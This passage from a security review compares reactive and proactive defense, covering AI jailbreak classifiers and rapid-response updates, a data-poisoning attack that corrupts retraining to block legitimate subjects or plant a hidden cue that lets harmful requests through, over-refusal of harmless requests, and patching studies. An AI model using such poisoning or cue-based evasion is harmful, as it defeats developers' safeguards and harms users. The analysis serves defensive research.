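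All five defenses refused more harmless requests than the original system. Peng and colleagues call the increase acceptable, and for guard fine-tuning they call it minimal. They had adjusted the retrained classifier to keep its original refusal rate. But they used harmless WildChat requests to train the defenses, and they acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because it had adapted to them. WildChat may also understate the problem because its compilers filtered out inappropriate content. A developer would expect more false positives among legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, such as a doctor's question about poisons.

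The benchmark covers only one round of adaptation. The researchers designed the altered versions themselves, to imitate what attackers might do next. Real attackers could study the updated classifier for its particular weaknesses. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knows how the response works might design attacks to exploit it.

They also name conditions much like those of Barth and colleagues, including timely detection and low-stakes failures. They suggest that attackers may first test a jailbreak on mildly harmful requests, which would give the developer time to react before the attackers try anything worse.

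### Corrupted training examples

A defender who learns from attacks has to trust the record of those attacks. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can turn the rapid-response method against the developer by submitting jailbreaks that corrupt the retraining data. The attacker in the experiments could not alter the legitimate examples or change any labels directly.

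The researchers retrained a screening classifier on 6,000 examples, half of them generated from observed jailbreaks and half legitimate. Corrupting about 1% of this data took 18 submissions. An attacker could use the corrupted data to make the classifier refuse legitimate requests or accept harmful ones.

| Attacker's aim | Share of training data corrupted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block questions about professional law | 1% | Classifier refused 98% of them |
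| Block questions in a particular format, such as multiple choice | 1% | Refused up to 100% |
| Block ordinary requests of all kinds | 5% | Refused 39–50%, compared with 0.8–3.2% without corruption |
| Let harmful requests through if they contain a hidden cue | 1% | Missed up to 96% |

When the researchers targeted five academic subjects one at a time, the classifier refused an average of 77.8% of questions on the targeted subject but only 4.7% on the others. A developer who checked only the overall refusal rate might miss such a narrow attack, even if lawyers or biologists found the service almost unusable. The hidden cue also helped disguise jailbreaks of the types the classifier had just learned to block.

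The decoys that can mislead Algorithm 1 are real attacks that the defender records correctly, but a corrupted example puts false information into the record, so the regret bound does not limit the damage. Montasser et al. and Goel et al. also assume that the learner eventually receives correct answers, so their guarantees do not cover this case.

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. The first used a language model to inspect each reported jailbreak before the system generated similar examples. The model missed 10.3% of the corrupted reports overall, including 24.1% of one kind, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At the overall miss rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 corrupted reports to get 18 past the inspection. The second remedy, cleaning the reports, worked badly because it often deleted everything or left traces of the corruption.

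The other remedy was to generate the examples with a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. This reduced the refusal rate from 98% to 0% in the test on professional law. Huang and colleagues caution that their attacks used fixed templates and that an attacker who adapted to the new model might succeed. Attackers have already defeated similar protections.

Huang and colleagues conclude that rapid response cannot combine fast adaptation, good generalization and resistance to corrupted data. Their experiments show a conflict between these aims but do not prove that it is unavoidable, and the second remedy removed the problem in the one case they tested. Replacing the model may have a drawback, since they expect a model specialized in rewording to resist corruption better but generate less useful examples.

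The results show that a developer should treat reported attacks as untrusted input. Checking the retrained classifier separately on many subjects and formats might reveal a sudden rise in refusals before release. Finding a hidden cue would be harder, because the classifier behaves normally until someone uses the cue.

### Combining classifiers, monitoring and fast updates

Some developers combine safeguards prepared in advance with later updates. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes this approach in detail for AI models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Huang and colleagues write that Anthropic's safeguards use rapid response and that OpenAI has proposed similar methods for AI agents.

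The first layer is proactive, since Anthropic trains its classifiers before release. They screen requests and replies as they occur. The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) by Sharma and colleagues. A language model generates training examples from a "constitution", a written description of what a model may and may not discuss. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the constitution and generate new examples.

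The other layers help Anthropic discover and answer jailbreaks that get through:

- Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards and look for jailbreaks that the first layer missed.
- A bug bounty program pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field.
- Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access credentials.
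- Adjustments to the classifiers can often fix a problem within 1 to 10 days. Problems that require a new kind of defense may take weeks or months.

The bounties let Anthropic learn from attacks without suffering the harm, much as a honeypot does. They also have to pay enough to draw skilled attackers away from other uses of their time. In a public challenge, the testers who found a universal jailbreak needed 50 hours on average, so Anthropic calculates that its highest bounty pays about $520 per hour.

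The challenge used an earlier set of classifiers and eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. Even a jailbreak that had worked on seven questions took at least three more hours to adapt so that it worked on the last. In an earlier test with 405 invited participants and more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak that gave detailed answers to most of the questions.

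Successful jailbreaks also tended to produce less detailed answers than a model without safeguards would give. The testers may have caused part of this difference, because they usually moved on once an answer was good enough to pass.

The classifiers made attacks take much more effort, but these results don't measure how well the released system is protected. Anthropic notes that its production classifiers are smaller and have a lower target for false positives, so they may be easier to evade. It also expects attackers to get better with practice. By May 2025, the bounty program and other tests had revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported having a fix for each.

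*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a later version that needs less computing power and disturbs fewer users. Small classifiers check every exchange and send only suspicious ones to larger classifiers. It also judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it, which corrects a weakness in earlier classifiers that looked at replies in isolation. It needs a fortieth of the computing power of a version that uses the large classifier for every exchange. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

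The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests per million. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the share of legitimate requests it blocks may be lower. With so few refusals, a developer has some room to block new attacks before users start to object.

These safeguards rely heavily on reacting even though the possible harm is catastrophic, which seems to contradict the advice of Barth and colleagues. Anthropic justifies this by saying that a single successful jailbreak would rarely be enough to cause a catastrophe. It expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. If a universal jailbreak becomes public and Anthropic blocks it within ten days, most people trying to use it for this purpose will lose access before they have the help they need.

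This reasoning depends on how attackers use the model. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might quickly obtain a complete plan and carry it out without further help. It considers this less likely than a long series of questions, but says that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance. Then a fix that takes even one day may come too late, and only the classifiers trained before release could prevent the harm.

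## What records of breaches and exploited vulnerabilities show

To test the 2010 result directly in the field, researchers would need a long record of the attacks on one organization and of the protection on each route at the time. They would also need to estimate what the best fixed defense would have achieved against the same attacks. Field studies have mostly addressed narrower questions, such as whether hospitals that buy security before a breach suffer fewer breaches later, and how many software flaws attackers ever use.

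### Hospitals that invested before or after a breach

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied the security purchases and breaches of 2,386 US healthcare organizations from 2005 to 2009. They called investments made before a breach proactive and those made in response to one reactive.

In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson disagrees with people who, much like Barth and colleagues, recommend observing attacks first and allocating effort afterwards. He argues that looking for weaknesses helps an organization learn, and urges hospitals to "stop chasing the past".

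The study uses a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies an organization's rate of security failures. A hazard ratio of 0.96 means the rate is 4% lower for each extra unit of spending. The figures below come from a version of the model that estimates spending from typical prices of products such as firewalls and antivirus software. The second row combines two of the published ratios.

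| Spending | Hazard ratio per unit | Change in failure rate for ten units |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive, without legal pressure | 0.960 | 34% lower |
| Proactive, with legal pressure | 0.991 | 9% lower |
| Reactive, without legal pressure | 0.998 | No clear effect |

Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* reports that proactive investments were associated with smaller breaches and lower notification costs. Kwon and Johnson conclude that such investments were more cost-effective than reactive ones.

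Legal pressure weakened the benefit of proactive spending, perhaps because organizations bought what the rules required without analyzing their own risks. But in the same model, an organization with no security spending had a failure rate about 79% lower if a law applied to it, so the weaker benefit doesn't show that the laws did harm.

The gap between proactive and reactive spending is less certain than the table suggests. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by about 1.6 or 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 2. Another version of the model, with a single yes-or-no variable for proactive investment, gives a failure rate 94% lower. Hospitals that bought early probably differed in other ways too, so the timing of the purchase may not explain all of that difference.

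Hospitals that invest in response to a breach are almost bound to have had a higher average risk to begin with, because high-risk hospitals are breached more often. Suppose half of all hospitals have a 10% yearly risk of a breach and the other half a 2% risk, and a new product halves the risk for any hospital. If the hospitals that buy it in advance come equally from both groups, their average risk afterwards is 3%. Among those that buy it after a breach, five out of six come from the high-risk group, and their average risk afterwards is 4.3%. The product would therefore seem to work less well when bought after a breach, even though it halves the risk for every hospital.

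Kwon and Johnson controlled for size and several other characteristics, and corrected statistically for self-selection. Such corrections can reduce the problem but rarely eliminate it. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 US-listed companies for eight years, also found that investment and breaches affect each other. According to Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018), a later study in the same journal as Kwon and Johnson's found that hospitals using more security technology did not necessarily have fewer breaches.

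Even if the hospital result is entirely causal, it is weak evidence about Algorithm 1. A reactive hospital in the study bought something after a breach rather than following a rule that weighs a long record of attacks. With only five years of data, it could hardly have had such a record, and the 2010 guarantee requires hundreds of attacks even for a system with two entrances. The study is better evidence about organizations that have few breaches to learn from, and it suggests that acting early works better for them.

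Managers may also respond poorly to incidents in practice. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates organizations that invest in incident response only once incidents become numerous, severe or costly enough. They build the capability too late, and they also get caught in a loop that keeps management unaware of the risks, presumably because an organization that handles incidents poorly overlooks many of them. Algorithm 1 does not wait for a threshold, but it also could not respond to attacks that nobody noticed.

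### The small share of flaws that attackers use

A single hospital sees few attacks, but defenders can also learn from attacks on others. This is easiest with software vulnerabilities, because thousands of organizations run the same programs and a public register gives each disclosed flaw a number, known as a CVE.

By November 13, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year. Attackers had targeted about 1.4% of them in real attacks, or 1,363 entries in VulnCheck's catalog (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The count was already more than double the total for all of 2025, and according to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

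*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains that VulnCheck calculates the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws it newly lists as exploited by the number published in the same period. Some of the newly listed flaws are years old, so the 1.4% is not quite the share of new flaws that attackers have used. In 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its catalog (VulnCheck, 2026). CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that only 422 of these were published that year, which is about 1% of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025.

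Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates only the published count. Counts of exploited flaws also vary by source. For the first eight months of 2026, the scoreboard lists 674 from several catalogs, whereas Google counted 141 (Greig, *Google*, 2026).

On any of these counts, attackers use a small minority of known flaws. Barth and colleagues imagined a vendor who finds five vulnerabilities when attackers know only one. VulnCheck's 2026 figures show about 74 published flaws for every exploited one. Microsoft's updates for October 2026 came with 1,415 security advisories. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited one of the flaws when Microsoft released the updates. Microsoft rated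 85 as critical, so even a team that fixed only those would have been preparing mostly for attacks that had not happened.

AI-assisted discovery has not yet much changed the proportion of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Garrity found 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%.

The other 98 or 99% of fixes may still be useful. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the share of recent flaws that have been exploited will rise. More importantly, attackers may ignore a flaw because most organizations have already fixed it. If defenders stopped patching until they saw an attack, many flaws that now look harmless might become worth exploiting. Like the 2010 theorems, the records don't show how attackers would respond to a different defense.

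Even if attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, defenders can face a lot of work as the total grows. VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. If it counted the later figure in the same way, it added another 868 in the next four and a half months, or about 193 a month.

### Fixing by severity or by signs of attack

Many organizations decide which flaws to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from properties such as the damage it could do and how hard it is to exploit. This method is proactive because the score does not depend on whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

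Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, applied a method that researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Those researchers compared smoking rates among lung cancer patients and similar people without cancer. Allodi and Massacci compared how often a warning sign appeared in flaws that attackers had exploited and in randomly chosen flaws of a similar kind. This let them estimate how much risk a defender would remove by fixing every flaw with that sign.

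*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), an earlier paper by Allodi and Massacci, compares three such signs. Fixing flaws just because they have a high severity score reduces risk negligibly. Fixing flaws that have a published proof of concept, a program that demonstrates the attack, reduces it somewhat more. Fixing flaws that criminals can buy tools for on black markets reduces it by far the most, and the paper compares the benefit to wearing a seat belt.

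This favors evidence about attackers over judgments of how bad a flaw could be. However, attack tools can be on sale before anyone uses them, so a defender who watches the black market learns what attackers are preparing to do and may be able to act before the first victim is hit. A purely reactive defender would not use that information.

Better forecasts can also recover some of the advantage without any current evidence. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) uses the same information as the severity score but weighs a flaw's impact against the complexity of exploiting it, a trade-off seen in attackers' past choices. Patching by this measure reduced risk at least as much as current best practice, with about half as many patches. The severity score seems to do badly partly because it models attackers poorly, which proactive defenders can correct.

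### A government list of observed attacks

In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) based an official policy on observed attacks. Its directive to federal civilian agencies, *BOD 22-01*, set up a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw enters the catalog if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and there is a clear way to fix it. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021.

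CISA prioritized flaws known to be exploited over those with high severity scores because attackers had used less than 4% of known flaws and often combined several with modest scores. A defender who worked down from the highest scores would reach those modest flaws late. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 22-01* (2022) compares 787 flaws in the catalog of exploited vulnerabilities with 56,342 that had high or critical scores. Even if all 787 had such scores, an agency that went by score alone would have to deal with about 72 flaws for each one in the catalog.

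The catalog lets an agency learn from an attack without being its victim, which solves one of the main problems of reactive defense. It also moves a flaw to the top of the list after one confirmed attack, which would look like bug-chasing in the 2010 model. But unlike the budget in that model, a patch stays in place when staff move on to the next flaw, so attackers cannot simply go back to the old one.

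CISA never intended agencies to rely on the catalog alone, and they still had to deal with other serious flaws. In June 2026, a new directive made the policy more proactive. Agencies must now also consider whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them (CISA, 2026). They can defer lower-risk flaws. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies must fix flaws with the worst combination of these factors within three days. In some cases, they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch.

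A catalog of exploited vulnerabilities helps only if someone notices the attacks and adds the flaws promptly. In November 2026, organizations published more than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a free system for health records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck put deliberately vulnerable copies online and recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, the first within a day of the flaws receiving their identification numbers. The attacks used eight flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalog by December 4. VulnCheck has an interest in pointing out the omission, because it publishes a rival catalog and had itself disclosed many of the flaws. Still, a clinic that relied on CISA's catalog would have had no warning about these eight flaws by that date.

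Many organizations would be slow to act even if warned. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. It also reports that 31% of the breaches in Verizon's study began with an exploited vulnerability, so even perfect patching would not have closed the entry points used in most of them.

### Switching off protections that no longer catch anything

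Reactive defense can also mean removing protection. In *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms*, Katz and Livshits (2016) point out that attackers abandon old methods, but defenders seldom retire the protections against those methods because they can rarely prove that a protection has become useless. The old protections continue to slow systems down, cost money to maintain and raise false alarms.

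One proposal is to enable and disable protections according to evidence of current attacks. Simulations tested this on Snort, a program that compares network traffic with signatures of known attacks, using records covering about nine years. Disabling signatures when there was no sign of the corresponding attack removed about 9.2 million false alarms, or roughly 2,800 a day, and cut the false-alarm rate by about 20%, but it also caused the system to miss a moderate number of real attacks.

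This is the field evidence closest to the 2010 model. The defender has a long record and a rule that follows observed attacks, and protection has drawbacks that limit how much is worthwhile. However, Katz and Livshits compare the rule with leaving every signature on, which is the usual practice but may not be the best fixed choice. They also count false alarms and missed attacks separately, so whether fewer false alarms justify more missed attacks depends on how much damage a missed attack does.

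Switching off a protection can leave the defender unable to detect the attack that the protection used to catch. Katz and Livshits therefore have the system calculate a sampling strategy. The calculation took seconds in the simpler cases and usually under two and a half minutes in the others. Xu and colleagues' random patrols serve a similar purpose.

Katz and Livshits found that if disabling a protection brought an attack back, the system could respond in time to prevent mass exploitation. That is reassuring for a defender who looks after many machines and can accept a few infections. It would be less reassuring for the first victims, or for a defender facing an attacker who waits for a protection to be disabled and needs only one successful intrusion.
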